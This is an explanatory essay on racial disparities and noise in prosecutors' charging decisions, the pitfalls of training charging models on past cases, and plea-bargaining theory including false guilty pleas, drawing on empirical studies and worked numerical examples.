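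The Black men's sentences were about 70 percent longer on average. The arrest offence, criminal record and other starting characteristics explained most of the difference, but a gap of about 9 percent remained. Prosecutors' decisions to file mandatory minimum charges could explain more than half of that gap.

Rehavi and Starr tested several other explanations, and the result barely changed when they accounted for details in the arresting officers' notes (such as guns or child victims), local poverty rates, or whether the defendant had a court-appointed lawyer. But the arrest offence is only a rough guide to what someone did. The true gap in charging could be larger than the estimate if officers exaggerated Black suspects' conduct, or smaller if they played it down. Rehavi and Starr think exaggeration is more likely, given other research on policing, but they do not claim to have proved discrimination.

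State records show a similar pattern. *Partisan Prosecutions*, a study of 39 million charges in Texas, Virginia and Washington, reports that Black defendants face charges carrying prison terms 11 to 14 percent longer on average. The gap persists among people with the same arrest charge and similar criminal records. Carlos Berdejó found in Wisconsin that plea bargaining can add to the disparity.

Even a fact that looks objective may reflect a prosecutor's choice. *Racial Bias by Prosecutors* (Sloan, 2019) describes research by Tuttle on federal crack cocaine cases, in which an unusual number of recorded drug weights cluster around the thresholds for mandatory minimum sentences. Prosecutors probably push some amounts just over a threshold, to the disadvantage of Black and Hispanic defendants. A charging tool trained on these files would treat the recorded weight as a simple measurement.

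### Random assignment in Manhattan

Sloan's own study relies on the way the Manhattan district attorney's office assigns misdemeanours. A prosecutor who is ready for a new case gets the one that has waited longest and can't look at it beforehand. So on any given day, a prosecutor's race should be unrelated to the strength of the cases she receives. Sloan criticises Rehavi and Starr's approach because federal prosecutors may choose their cases, and because the Black and white defendants being compared may have differed in ways the data did not capture.

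Sloan calculated how much the conviction rate for Black defendants differed between white and Black prosecutors, and compared this with the difference for white defendants. This cancels out any tendency of white prosecutors to be tougher on everyone, and any general difference between Black and white defendants' cases.

For property crimes such as shoplifting, having a prosecutor of the other race raised the chance of conviction by five percentage points, about half the gap in conviction rates between Black and white defendants for these crimes. Most of the effect came from fewer dismissals, and it was largest for people with no criminal record. Sloan found no clear effect for other crimes, which made up 62 percent of the sample. *Defendant/Prosecutor Cross-Racial Pairing Effects on Convictions* (2025), a more recent version of the study, covers 75,666 cases. Among Black defendants charged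 with property crimes, the conviction rate was 65 percent with a white prosecutor and 61 percent with a Black one. White defendants' rates were similar regardless of the prosecutor's race.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than Rehavi and Starr's comparison, but Sloan's method would show no bias if Black and white prosecutors were equally harsh toward Black defendants. It also measures convictions, not charges, although about 60 percent of the misdemeanours had the same prosecutor from screening to the end. Many of these prosecutors were in their first year, so the result may not apply to experienced ones.

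### San Francisco and the weight of a criminal record

In San Francisco, much of the disparity was already present at arrest. Black residents made up 6 percent of the population in 2010 but 41 percent of arrests and 38 percent of the criminal cases filed between 2008 and 2011, according to a Courthouse News article about a study by Steven Raphael and John MacDonald. The figures suggest that prosecutors carried over most of the disparity from arrests and added little when they filed cases. But the figures don't show how many of those cases should have been filed or how severe the charges were.

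In *An Analysis of Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Case Dispositions*, MacDonald and Raphael (2017) combined the district attorney's files with jail records and statewide criminal histories. They could then check how much of the disparity remained after adjusting for each case's characteristics and whether the defendant was in jail before trial.

In late 2014 California voters passed Proposition 47, which turned a group of drug and property felonies into misdemeanours. In *Effect of scaling back punishment on racial and ethnic disparities* (2020), MacDonald and Raphael compared San Francisco cases from before and after the vote. They concluded that racial gaps might narrow if states gave less weight to criminal history, pretrial detention and probation status when deciding who is eligible for prison for less serious drug and property offences. All three can produce a disparity even if prosecutors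 apply the law the same way to everyone.

KTVU's *Black people in San Francisco treated unfairly starting at booking stage* reported on another study, which looked at 10,753 cases from the city's public defender and concluded that unfair treatment of Black people began when police booked them into jail. A police spokesman replied that officers need only probable cause to make an arrest, and that whether a case goes forward depends on what the district attorney can prove.

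The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Rehavi and Starr looked at the severity of federal charges after an arrest, Sloan at how the prosecutor's race affects misdemeanour convictions, and MacDonald and Raphael at what happened to cases across one city's system.

Researchers who study unequal charging must decide how to treat criminal records, a problem that better data can't fully solve. In Rehavi and Starr's sample, the gap in the median sentence between Black and white men arrested for similar offences was 34 percent. It fell to 13 percent when they also adjusted for criminal history. If those records accurately reflect past conduct, most of the 34 percent gap is legitimate. If heavier policing made some of the records longer, the adjustment hides part of the unfairness.

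### Prosecutors who discount a criminal record

Some prosecutors seem to adjust for this themselves. Shaffer describes two real cases from 2017, giving the defendants the invented names Cody Helms and Darius Miles. Police in Alamance County, North Carolina, arrested both men for breaking and entering. Each had one earlier conviction for the same crime and two for cocaine possession, and each faced eight to ten months in prison. Cody was white and Darius was Black. The prosecutor reduced Darius's charge to a misdemeanour, and Darius got six months of probation. Cody still faced the felony charge and went to prison for eight months.

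To see whether this was typical, Shaffer examined 336,000 records from the state's felony courts between 2010 and 2019. Each additional prior conviction raised the chance of a prison sentence by 9.0 percentage points for white defendants and by 7.2 points for Black defendants with similar arrests and records. Black and white defendants without felony records went to prison at similar rates.

Shaffer and two colleagues also surveyed 203 prosecutors about why Black people were more likely to end up in prison. Shaffer linked the answers to 66,603 of the prosecutors' earlier cases. Offices assign felony cases within each unit more or less at random, so prosecutors in the same unit should receive similar cases. Prosecutors who blamed racial bias at least as much as differences in conduct accounted for the entire discount. Those who blamed conduct more sent Black and white defendants with similar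 files to prison at equal rates.

The survey took place after the cases ended, so a wish to look progressive in 2020 could not have changed the outcomes. But prosecutors' experience with those cases may have influenced their beliefs. Judges and defence lawyers may also have contributed to the pattern.

It is also unclear whether the discount made punishment fairer. Shaffer says it could be a welcome correction for past bias, too small a correction, or an overcorrection that was unfair to people like Cody. She found that prior convictions predicted rearrest better for white defendants than for Black ones. This suggests that a Black defendant's record was weaker evidence of his conduct, but rearrest also depends on whom police choose to stop.

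North Carolina prosecutors have not always reduced racial disparities. *Brokers of Bias in the Criminal System* (Harrington and Shaffer, 2025) examines defendants from 1995 to 2019 whose criminal records were just long enough to require a prison sentence. Prosecutors could often avoid the requirement by reducing the charge. They were less likely to do this for Black defendants at the start of the period but more likely by the end. The change came entirely from the kinds of cases that usually begin with a police stop rather than a victim's report. A model trained on all 25 years would therefore average two opposite patterns.

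Individual prosecutors also differ widely. Harrington and Shaffer (2026), in *Gatekeepers of Disparities*, estimate that a prosecutor one standard deviation below the average reduces the racial gap in incarceration by 1.3 percentage points, or about 40 percent of the overall gap. Black and Democratic prosecutors reduce it more on average, but most of the variation is among prosecutors of the same race and politics.

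Prosecutors can also learn to read police reports more sceptically. In their draft paper *Learning About Police Bias*, Harrington and Shaffer find that body cameras reduced racial disparities in incarceration in North Carolina by 14 percent. Changes in arrests explain only a sixth of this reduction. Harrington and Shaffer roughly estimate that a quarter of it came from prosecutors learning about the police, since prosecutors with more exposure to the cameras came to see officers as less reliable and more biased. Software that works only from written reports would have no comparable way to learn this.

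### A worked example of training on past charges

A model can look accurate by repeating a disparity, as this example with invented numbers shows. In one year, 1,000 people from a city's Eastside and 1,000 from its Westside each steal a jacket of the same value. Police patrol the Eastside more heavily, so they arrest 400 Eastsiders and 200 Westsiders. Past patrols were just as uneven, so more of the arrested Eastsiders already have an arrest on file. Prosecutors charge 90 percent of the people with an earlier arrest and divert 90 percent of those without one.

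| Invented figures | Eastside | Westside |
|---|---|---|
| People who stole a jacket | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People arrested | 400 | 200 |
| Arrested people with an earlier arrest | 300 | 60 |
| People whom prosecutors charged | 280 | 68 |
| People whom the model would charge | 300 | 60 |

A company trains a model on these files after removing race and address. The model learns to charge everyone who has an earlier arrest and divert everyone else. This rule matches what prosecutors did in 540 of the 600 cases, or 90 percent, a figure that would help the company sell the model.

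Prosecutors charged 70 percent of the arrested Eastsiders and 34 percent of the arrested Westsiders. The model would widen the gap, charging 75 percent and 30 percent, because it turns a strong tendency into a rule without exceptions. The disparity is larger still among everyone who stole a jacket, arrested or not. The model would charge 300 Eastsiders and 60 Westsiders, five times as many for the same conduct, and most of that difference comes from policing.

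A rule that treated all 600 people alike would score much lower, matching past decisions in 58 percent of cases if it charged everyone and 42 percent if it diverted everyone. An earlier arrest can sometimes justify a tougher response, but in this city it mostly reflects where police patrol. The company could avoid widening the gap by showing prosecutors a probability instead of a yes-or-no recommendation, but the original gap would remain.

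### How a model could drop a human correction

A model could also remove a correction that prosecutors had been making. In another invented county, 400 people face the same new charge, and each has one earlier drug conviction. For 100 of them, that conviction came from a street squad that local prosecutors know for its doubtful searches. Prosecutors reduce the charge for 60 of these 100 people and pursue a felony against the other 40. They pursue a felony against 240 of the remaining 300.

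The criminal record lists the offence and the date but not the squad, so the model cannot distinguish the two groups. Prosecutors chose a felony in 280 of the 400 cases, so the model recommends a felony in all of them. If prosecutors followed it, the felony rate for people with a conviction from the squad would rise from 40 percent to 100 percent. The model's recommendations would differ from past decisions in 120 cases, and in half of these, prosecutors had discounted the squad's work. A standard accuracy report would list all 120 as errors.

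Shaffer made a similar calculation with real data, asking what would have happened in 2019 if North Carolina had required equal treatment of people with similar arrests and records, or had used a formula based only on those two facts. Black residents were 3.8 times as likely as white residents to receive a prison sentence, and under the rule they would have been 4.6 times as likely. If prosecutors had treated Black defendants the way they treated similar white defendants, 696 more Black people with felony records would have gone to prison that year, an increase of about 26 percent. If they had treated everyone like the average defendant with a similar file, the increase would have been about 10 percent. The calculation assumes nothing else would have changed. It is not a test of any software, but a charging tool that relied mainly on the arrest and the record would work much like this formula.

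Designers could try to preserve the correction by telling the model each defendant's race. Shaffer cites research showing that algorithms with access to race can learn to give less weight to information that past bias has distorted. This would be legally risky in a prosecutor's office. Rehavi and Starr note that the Constitution does not allow officials to justify discrimination with statistics about a group, even accurate ones. A prosecutor who quietly discounts a record leaves little evidence of her reasons, but a race variable in a program would be easy to find and challenge. It might be safer to record how each earlier case began, so the model could treat a conviction that followed a street stop differently from one that followed a victim's report.

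A model that pulled all prosecutors toward the average would help some defendants. Harrington and Shaffer's findings on individual prosecutors imply that some widen the racial gap, and a model could restrain them. But it would put the same pressure on prosecutors who narrow the gap.

### Why agreement with past charges is not correctness

Developers often test a model by checking how often it reproduces past decisions. But a charging decision records what one prosecutor did with the evidence and time available, and it may have been a mistake. A model that perfectly copied the initial charges would also recommend charges in the many misdemeanour cases that, as Natapoff reported, end in dismissal.

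Using convictions as the standard would solve only part of the problem, because a guilty plea leaves the evidence untested. When prosecutors decline a case, there is no verdict, so nobody can check whether a charge would have held up in court.

Old decisions can also reflect laws and policies that no longer apply. A model trained on San Francisco cases from before Proposition 47 would recommend felony charges for offences that are now misdemeanours. Changes in office policy are harder to spot because the criminal code stays the same. Amaral and colleagues describe how Larry Krasner introduced policies in Philadelphia meant to make prosecution more lenient at two important stages of a case. A model trained on his predecessors' files would have kept making recommendations based on the policies that voters had just rejected.

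Some past charges may have increased crime. In *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (2023), Amanda Agan, Jennifer Doleac and Anna Harvey examined nonviolent misdemeanours in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. Cases there were assigned to prosecutors more or less at random, and some prosecutors dropped many more than others. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of dropping borderline cases, which a strict prosecutor would pursue and a lenient one would not. Dropping such a case reduced the person's chance of facing a new criminal complaint within two years by roughly half, and the benefit was greatest for people without a criminal record. The result doesn't apply to cases that nearly every prosecutor would pursue, but a recommendation is most likely to change the outcome in borderline cases. If most prosecutors chose to charge in those cases, a model trained on their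 decisions would recommend charging too.

Prosecutors also vary in how well they judge risk. Harrington, Murdock and Shaffer asked 162 North Carolina prosecutors how often different groups of defendants were rearrested for violent crimes, and compared the answers with the outcomes of their cases. Prosecutors whose beliefs were one standard deviation more accurate reduced violent crime by 6 percent without sending more people to prison. A model trained on the whole office's decisions would also learn from the less accurate prosecutors, and would score lower whenever it departed from their decisions.

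A model that closely matches an office's past charging decisions has picked up the office's habits, which could help a supervisor find unusual cases to review. But an accuracy figure, such as the 97 percent reported for a Chinese charging system, means little until the developers explain what they counted as correct. In a better test, several experienced prosecutors would decide the same files independently, without seeing the original charge, and researchers would then check whether the model made worse recommendations for one group than for another. Even that test would miss any bias that the prosecutors shared or that police had written into the files.

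## What happens when many prosecutors charge the same case

Court records can't show how two prosecutors would have handled the same case, because only one of them decides it. Researchers can test this with a *vignette experiment*, in which they send the same fictional case to many prosecutors and ask each what they would charge. They can also randomly vary one or two facts, such as the suspect's race. Since the rest of the file stays the same, any difference in charging that is too large to be chance must come from the facts they varied.

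For decades, researchers have used fictional cases to compare prosecutors. In *Standard Case Set* (1980), Jacoby gave 30 cases to 356 assistant prosecutors in four jurisdictions, and in *Prosecutorial Decisionmaking* (1982), Jacoby, Mellon and colleagues tested 855 prosecutors in 15 jurisdictions. Much later, a survey by Christopher Robertson, Shima Baradaran Baughman and Megan Wright provided the first randomized test of how a suspect's race and class affect charging.

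### The man at the train station

The three law professors emailed 4,484 state and local prosecutors across the United States, and 542 completed the survey, which took about fifteen minutes. The respondents had an average of 12.5 years' experience, and 90 percent were white.

Each prosecutor read two police reports about a 29-year-old man at a train station. His girlfriend had just left him, he was slightly drunk, and he was begging for the fare home. When people refused, he shouted obscenities and banged on the turnstiles with the bottom of a knife. He grabbed one woman's arm while the knife hung in his other hand, but he didn't threaten her. Many people were frightened, but nobody was hurt. He had no criminal record, and he gave up the knife when the police asked.

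The survey listed 16 possible charges, one of them a felony, with definitions and penalties, so every prosecutor worked from the same law. The team designed the case so that a reasonable prosecutor could either charge or drop it.

### No detectable effect of race or class

*Race and Class* (Robertson, Baughman and Wright, 2019) compared five versions of the case. In four, the man was Black or white and worked as an accountant or in fast food. The fifth left out his race and job. The 467 prosecutors in this analysis were about equally severe in felony charges, fines and jail time, whichever version they read.

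The result surprised the team. In a University of Arizona news release, *Prosecutors' race, class bias may not drive criminal justice disparities* (2020), Robertson suggested that years of public scrutiny and training might have made prosecutors more careful. He also said the study didn't settle the question and that he still supported hiding race from prosecutors.

The experiment could have missed real bias for several reasons. Only 12 percent of the prosecutors who received the invitation finished the survey, and they may differ from those who didn't. Their answers also had no effect on anyone's liberty. And people may hide their biases when they know that researchers are studying them, as City Journal, the magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, points out.

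The sample was also small for detecting racial bias. If the five groups were equal in size, about 187 prosecutors read about a Black man and 187 about a white man. About 16 percent of all respondents charged a felony, so chance alone could easily make the two groups' felony rates differ by as much as seven percentage points. The study could therefore have missed a real bias of five points, the size of Sloan's estimate for property crime convictions in Manhattan.

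Opposite biases could also cancel out. Each prosecutor saw only one version, so the experiment measured an average difference and couldn't show whether some prosecutors were harsher on the Black suspect and others more lenient. Harrington and Shaffer found both kinds of prosecutor in North Carolina's court records.

But the experiment and the court records may both be right. The man at the station had no criminal record, and the police described him in the same words whatever his race. This excluded longer records and harsher reports, two of the main ways that unequal policing can affect a charge. The experiment is good evidence that a suspect's stated race has no large average effect on volunteers judging one minor case, but much weaker evidence about whether real charging is fair.

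### How far apart the answers were

*Inside the Black Box of Prosecutor Discretion* (Robertson, Wright and Baughman, 2022) reports that prosecutors in the full survey disagreed widely about what the man deserved. Eighteen of the 542 declined to charge him. Nearly 80 percent filed more than one charge. The most common number was two, the average was 3.15, and one prosecutor chose 11. More than 70 percent wanted no jail time. Most of the others asked for less than 30 days, but some wanted months and at least one wanted two years. About 42 percent recommended a fine, usually under $500 but in one case $5,000.

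Prosecutors sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same fact. Many saw the man's clean record as a reason for leniency, but one recommended two weeks in jail to give a first offender "a taste of jail". Reutter's *Study Examines the 'Black Box' of Prosecutorial Charging and Plea Bargaining Discretion* reports that 222 prosecutors considered the man's mental health or emotional needs. Many wanted counselling or treatment instead of punishment. One asked for 65 days in a psychiatric facility, five years of probation and a $500 fine.

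Some prosecutors filed charges they didn't expect to keep. Seventy-one mentioned plea negotiations, and one explained that he tended to overcharge because he couldn't add charges later but could always dismiss them. Another would have dropped the misdemeanours in return for a felony plea, to build a record that would count against the man if he offended again. Others would file only the charges they thought the man deserved. A model trained on initial charges would learn from both kinds of filing, and could recommend a charge meant only for bargaining as if it were the right one.

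City Journal argues that bargaining might make the final outcomes more similar, since a prosecutor who starts high may settle for much the same result as one who starts low. That is plausible, but the survey didn't test it, because it asked prosecutors what they would seek and involved no negotiation with a defence lawyer. The sentences they recommended also varied a great deal.

Whether the prosecutors were too severe is open to debate. Inquest's *Cracking the Black Box* called it concerning that almost all of them charged a man who had hurt nobody and seemed to have mental health problems. City Journal replied that a man who grabs a stranger while holding a knife terrorises the people around him, and that many readers would find modest fines and suspended sentences reasonable. The survey can't settle this, because it has no correct answer to compare with the prosecutors' choices.

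Baughman (2025), in *Do Prosecutorial Declination Trends Provide Hope For Reducing Mass Incarceration?*, argues from the survey that prosecutors with a free choice in borderline cases overwhelmingly charge, so reformers shouldn't expect declinations alone to reduce imprisonment much. But charging created no further work for the respondents, who had no other files waiting and no reluctant witness to call. Real prosecutors decline many cases for such reasons. The 97 percent charging rate is therefore a useful human baseline for language models given similar files, but a poor estimate of how often prosecutors in a busy office charge.

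### Which reasons went with which choices

Wright, Cain and Baughman (2024), in *Dimensions of Prosecutor Decisions*, analyzed the same survey using *correspondence analysis*, which maps the answers so that each reason appears near the recommendations it tends to accompany. The contrast between jail and alternatives such as treatment accounted for 59 percent of the variation the technique picked up. The contrast between a felony charge and outcomes less damaging to the man's criminal record accounted for another 25 percent.

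One of these milder outcomes is *deferred prosecution*, in which the defendant pleads guilty but the case is dismissed if he completes probation. In a *suspended sentence*, the conviction stands but probation replaces jail. Prosecutors could make more than one recommendation, so the shares below add up to more than 100 percent.

| Recommendation | Share of prosecutors | What went with it |
|---|---|---|
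| Felony charge | 16% | Nothing strongly |
| Jail | 28% | Fear or threat, the knife, deterrence, teaching a lesson |
| Fine | 42% | Harm to the public |
| Deferred prosecution or suspended sentence | 56% | No injury, no record, the man's finances; small offices, experienced prosecutors and heads of offices |
| Treatment, community service or another alternative | Nearly 40% | Mental health, the victim's wishes, plea bargaining; large jurisdictions |

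The pattern is clearest in the explanations for jail, 56 percent of which mentioned fear or threat, compared with only about a quarter of those for deferred prosecution, suspended sentences or alternatives. This doesn't prove that fear caused the harsher recommendation, since a prosecutor might decide on jail first and then look for reasons. Prosecutors who charged a felony rarely mentioned that nobody was hurt.

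The findings about experience are weaker. Prosecutors with more than ten years in the job made up 47 percent of the sample and 46 percent of those who recommended deferred prosecution or a suspended sentence, so on this measure they were no more lenient than less experienced prosecutors. The raw figures differ more for the felony charge, since prosecutors with ten years' experience or less made up 53 percent of the sample but 68 percent of those who chose it. Wright and colleagues present their analysis as a source of hypotheses rather than a test of them, and the link between experience and leniency still needs to be tested.

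### Noise and local policy

The disagreement strengthens the case for consistency, but some differences between prosecutors are legitimate. *Noise* is variation that depends on who happens to open the file. *Local policy* is variation set by someone who runs the office and answers to voters. A man jailed because his file went to one prosecutor rather than another has good reason to complain. He has less reason if he was jailed because his county elected a district attorney who promised to prosecute anyone who threatens people with a knife.

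A single national figure can't show whether the outcome depends on the county or on the prosecutor. Suppose that ten prosecutors in each of two counties read the train station case, and ten of the twenty choose diversion. If nine of those ten work in the same county, the county accounts for 64 percent of the variation in decisions, and the outcome depends mostly on where the police arrested the man. If five work in each county, the county accounts for none of the variation, and the outcome depends entirely on which prosecutor he gets.

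The survey offers only hints about which situation is more common. Felony charges were most frequent in the South Atlantic states, and City Journal suggests that regional cultures explain some of the spread. But some regional groups were tiny. Only about five prosecutors came from the West South Central states, and all of them wanted a fine. Baughman and Lillquist note that region left most of the variation unexplained. That suggests a lot of noise, although differences between offices in the same region could explain some of the remaining variation.

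Prosecutors' descriptions of their offices also suggest noise. About 72 percent said a front-line prosecutor makes charging and plea decisions alone. About 46 percent had no internal charging guidelines, and another 45 percent had guidelines they didn't have to follow. Prosecutors with guidelines showed no clear preference for any outcome, which isn't surprising if most of them could ignore the rules.

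To measure noise directly, researchers need many prosecutors from the same office. For *The Anatomy of Discretion*, Frederick and Stemen (2012) gave ten fictional cases to 62 prosecutors in one county. They also interviewed staff there and in a second county about how managers kept personal opinions from making results inconsistent. Supervisors approved pleas, and many teams discussed individual cases at regular "roundtables". Some prosecutors said that "do justice" didn't tell them how to handle a case, so the only sensible approach was to treat similar defendants alike.

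Wright and colleagues argue that differences between offices and jurisdictions can be justified, while differences due to a prosecutor's experience or rank cannot. The first claim needs some care because not every difference between offices is a policy that voters chose. Large jurisdictions may recommend treatment more often because they have more treatment programmes, and a small county without a drug court may never have decided against one.

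*Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement* (2025) disputes the assumption that prosecutors normally decide on the facts of each case rather than by general criteria. Defenders of case-by-case discretion might rely on that assumption to object to any broad policy, whoever chose it. If prosecutors already follow unwritten rules about whole categories of cases, an announced policy on marijuana possession departs less from normal practice than its critics suggest.

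### One model for every office

If every office used the same model, and it always gave the same answer to the same file, noise would disappear. As a rough estimate from the survey, prosecutors drawn at random from the sample would charge about 160 of 1,000 men like the one at the station with a felony and decline to charge about 33. A model that gave the most common answer would charge all 1,000 with misdemeanours. About 160 men would avoid a felony charge, but about 33 who would otherwise not have been charged would face a misdemeanour.

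If the model leaned slightly too far toward severity, all 1,000 defendants could face the felony charge. Human errors don't cancel out for the people they affect, since leniency toward one defendant doesn't help another who goes to jail. But they leave evidence, because a defence lawyer can point to similar defendants who got better terms from other prosecutors. If everyone got the same excessive charge, there would be no milder case to point to. A shared error would be easier to correct once found, since a developer can change one model faster than an office can retrain hundreds of prosecutors.

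A shared model would also remove differences between counties that voters chose, unless each office could set its own rules. With local rules, the model could reduce inconsistency within a county while keeping the differences between counties. Each district attorney would first have to decide what the rules were, and many offices have never written any down.

City Journal suggests a cheaper first step, in which an office gives its own prosecutors the same fictional case and looks for extreme answers. Supervisors could ask the outliers for their reasons, since an outlier might be too harsh or might have noticed something the rest of the office missed. The cases that split the staff would also show the district attorney where the office needs a policy, even if it never buys a model.

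## How plea bargaining works and where it fails

Most charges lead to a negotiation rather than a trial, so two prosecutors who file the same charge can end the case very differently. Crespo (2018) summarises the conventional account in *The Hidden Law of Plea Bargaining*. In that account, constitutional law puts almost no limits on how prosecutors bargain. In theory, the defendant's right to go to trial limits them instead, since nobody has to accept an offer that is worse than a trial. A tool that recommended plea terms would need to estimate what a trial is worth to each side.

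### What a plea is worth

The standard theory is the *shadow-of-trial model*, which assumes that both sides bargain with the likely result of a trial in mind. Suppose a man faces a robbery charge that would bring ten years in prison, and a jury has a 60 percent chance of convicting him. If the same case went to trial many times, he would serve six years on average. He should therefore accept any offer below six years and refuse any offer above it:

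Highest acceptable plea = chance of conviction × sentence after trial = 0.6 × 10 years = 6 years

Bushway, Redlich and Norris (2014) explain in *An Explicit Test Of Plea Bargaining In The "Shadow Of The Trial"* how attitudes to risk affect plea bargains. A cautious defendant might accept seven years to avoid the risk of ten, while one more willing to take risks might hold out for five. A defendant might also accept a slightly longer sentence to avoid the time and legal fees of a trial. The prosecutor can do the same calculation, and she saves the work of a trial if they agree.

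If bargains followed this rule, they would be about as fair as trials. The people who faced the strongest evidence of the worst crimes would get the longest sentences. The rules that protect defendants at trial would still help those who plead guilty. An illegal search, for example, would lower the chance of conviction and so the sentence a prosecutor could demand. Bibas (2004) sets out this argument in *Plea Bargaining Outside the Shadow of Trial* before attacking it.

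But the same formula can make it look sensible for an innocent person to plead guilty. An innocent woman with a 20 percent chance of conviction, who faces ten years if convicted, would serve two years on average if she went to trial. If the prosecutor offers six months, her expected time in prison falls by a year and a half if she pleads guilty, even though she had an 80 percent chance of avoiding conviction at trial. The same offer would reduce her expected time in prison at any chance of conviction above 5 percent.

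### More charges from the same evidence

*Charge stacking* means adding counts or heavier charges for the same conduct, which raises the possible sentence. The table shows how this affects the two invented defendants, assuming that a jury would convict on all counts or none and that the man would serve his sentences one after the other.

| Invented case | Chance of conviction | Sentence after trial | Highest acceptable plea |
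|---|---|---|---|
| Man charged with robbery | 60% | 10 years | 6 years |
| Same man, with an added five-year count | 60% | 15 years | 9 years |
| Same added count, but a witness has become unsure | 40% | 15 years | 6 years |
| Innocent woman | 20% | 10 years | 2 years |
| Same woman, with a 25-year mandatory minimum | 20% | 25 years | 5 years |

The added count adds three years to the longest sentence the man would accept in a plea deal, even though the prosecutor has found no new evidence. It can also hide a loss of evidence. When the witness becomes unsure, the longest sentence he would accept on the original charge should fall to four years, but the extra count brings it back to six.

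The mandatory minimum also makes a three-year offer look like a good deal to the innocent woman, who would otherwise have refused it. A heavier charge may be harder to prove, but her chance of conviction would have to fall from 20 percent to 8 percent to cancel this effect.

Real gaps can be just as wide. Weldon Angelos turned down a 15-year offer on drug and gun charges in 2003, lost at trial and got 55 years, as Bellin recounts in *Plea Bargaining's Uncertainty Problem*. Three gun counts carried mandatory minimums that added up to 55 years, five for one count and 25 for each of the other two. According to the model, he should have taken the deal if he thought his chance of conviction was above 27 percent.

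Legislators sometimes pass severe laws because they expect prosecutors to use them in plea bargaining. In Judicature's *Plea Bargains* (2023), a discussion among lawyers and scholars, the law professor Carissa Byrne Hessick described witnesses telling state legislatures that it was fine to vote for overly broad statutes because prosecutors have discretion in plea bargaining. John Flynn, the district attorney in Buffalo, New York, described using that discretion leniently. A man caught with a gun faced 15 years to life because he had two earlier convictions. Flynn thought that was ridiculous for simple possession and offered him a much less serious charge. A harsher prosecutor could have used the same law to frighten the man into pleading guilty even if he had a good defence.

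### How large the trial penalty is

The *trial penalty* is the gap between the sentence offered for a plea and the sentence expected after conviction at trial. Bushway and colleagues cite an estimate that plea sentences average 69 percent of trial sentences in similar cases, which means people convicted at trial get sentences about 45 percent longer. In the 75 largest American counties, about 75 percent of trials end in conviction, so the model, which discounts the trial sentence by the chance of acquittal, would predict plea sentences at 75 percent of trial sentences. Most of the average discount could therefore reflect the chance of acquittal, leaving only a small part as punishment for demanding a trial.

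The average doesn't show whether individual bargains follow the model. Bushway and Redlich had earlier tested this with 35-year-old court records. The average plea sentence matched the average expected sentence at trial, but individual plea sentences often didn't match what that defendant could expect at trial. Abrams used different records and found that the average plea sentence was higher than the expected sentence at trial. All three researchers had to guess how defendants who pleaded guilty would have fared at trial, based on the results of those who were tried.

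To avoid that guess, Bushway and colleagues gave 1,585 prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges a hypothetical case and randomly varied some of the information in it. Each participant estimated the chance of conviction and the sentence after trial, and named the best plea they would offer or accept. The model, with minor changes, fitted the answers from prosecutors and defence lawyers but not those from judges. Lawyers can evidently reason this way about a hypothetical case, when they have no client in jail and no other cases to handle.

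### Lawyers' incentives and jail before trial

Bibas, a former federal prosecutor, argues that practice departs from the model partly because of what lawyers gain from a plea. A guilty plea counts as a win on a prosecutor's record, while a trial might end in a loss. Prosecutors therefore have a reason to take their strongest cases to trial and make irresistible offers in the weak ones. The model predicts that weak cases are more likely to go to trial, because their outcomes are harder to forecast and the two sides are more likely to disagree about them. If prosecutors bargain away most cases with dubious confessions, juries rarely hear how the police got those confessions.

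Defence lawyers can also have reasons to avoid a trial. Bibas cites Wayne County, Michigan, where courts paid appointed lawyers a flat fee, so a lawyer could earn $100 an hour by arranging a guilty plea but $15 an hour or less by going to trial. Prosecutors knew this, so they had less reason to offer good terms. In New Orleans, a public defender represented 418 people in seven months, which left little time to look for a defence that might have improved an offer.

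Jail before trial adds to the pressure to plead guilty, especially in minor cases, where the wait can be longer than the likely sentence. Suppose a man faces another three months in jail before trial, and the prosecutor offers to release him today if he pleads guilty. Even if he were certain of acquittal, he would spend less time in jail by accepting. In the Judicature discussion, Anjelica Hendricks, a former public defender in Philadelphia, cited research that found detained misdemeanour defendants 25 percent more likely to plead guilty than similar defendants who were free.

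Bellin accepts that these pressures affect bargains but thinks critics blame the wrong thing. A defendant with a bad lawyer would also have a bad lawyer at trial, and without an offer a detained person would stay in jail. Bellin describes Troy McAlister, who was in jail in San Francisco and faced life in prison on robbery charges. His lawyer thought he would probably win at trial, but McAlister took a deal that freed him the following month. Bellin also points to Alaska, which banned plea bargaining in 1975. People kept pleading guilty at almost the same rate, and sentences became more severe.

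Bellin argues that the problem plea bargaining itself creates is uncertainty, because defendants must often choose without enough information to tell whether an offer is good. *The Real Problem with Plea Bargaining*, a reply to Bellin, objects that plea bargaining can't be separated neatly from the rest of the system. For example, guilty pleas appear to keep judges from reviewing unconstitutional policing, so they can help preserve the background problems Bellin describes.

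If Bellin is right, a good software forecast that both sides could see would address the main fault in plea bargaining. But a tool trained on past bargains would also treat the effects of jail and poor lawyering as part of what a case is worth. It could accurately predict that a detained defendant will accept a worse offer, and then recommend that offer.

### Innocent people who plead guilty

Some innocent people plead guilty, even to the most serious crimes. In *Shining a Light on the Shadow-of-Trial Model*, Clatch (2018) describes Phillip Bivens, who was accused of raping and killing a woman in Mississippi in 1979. He could accept life in prison or go to trial and risk a death sentence. He pleaded guilty, and DNA tests cleared him in 2010. Redlich, Wilford and colleagues (2025) report in *Commonalities in false guilty plea cases* that about a quarter of the nearly 3,300 cases in the National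 Registry of Exonerations involved guilty pleas.

That figure does not measure how often innocent people plead guilty. Since nearly all American convictions come from guilty pleas, a quarter is surprisingly small. Innocent people may be more willing to risk a trial. But someone who pleads guilty in return for a short sentence also has little reason to spend years clearing his name, and the plea can make a later challenge harder.

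An experiment can measure the choice directly because the researchers know who is innocent. In *Pleading Innocents*, Edkins and Dervan (2013) told students at a small American technical university that they were in a study of problem solving. Each student worked on logic problems beside another student who was secretly helping the researchers. In half the sessions, this helper asked for answers during a part of the test meant to be done alone, and nearly every student gave them. In the other half, the helper stayed silent, so no one cheated.

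A research assistant then told each student that both papers had the same wrong answers, which had less than a 4 percent chance of happening by accident. The student could admit to cheating and lose the course credit promised for taking part, or go before an academic review board. The assistant said the board found 80 to 90 percent of students guilty. A student found guilty would lose the credit, have an adviser notified and have to take ethics training.

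Of the 37 students who had cheated, 33 (89 percent) took the deal, as did 22 (56 percent) of the 39 innocent students. The researchers varied the training from three seminars to a semester-long course, but found no effect on how many students accepted the deal.

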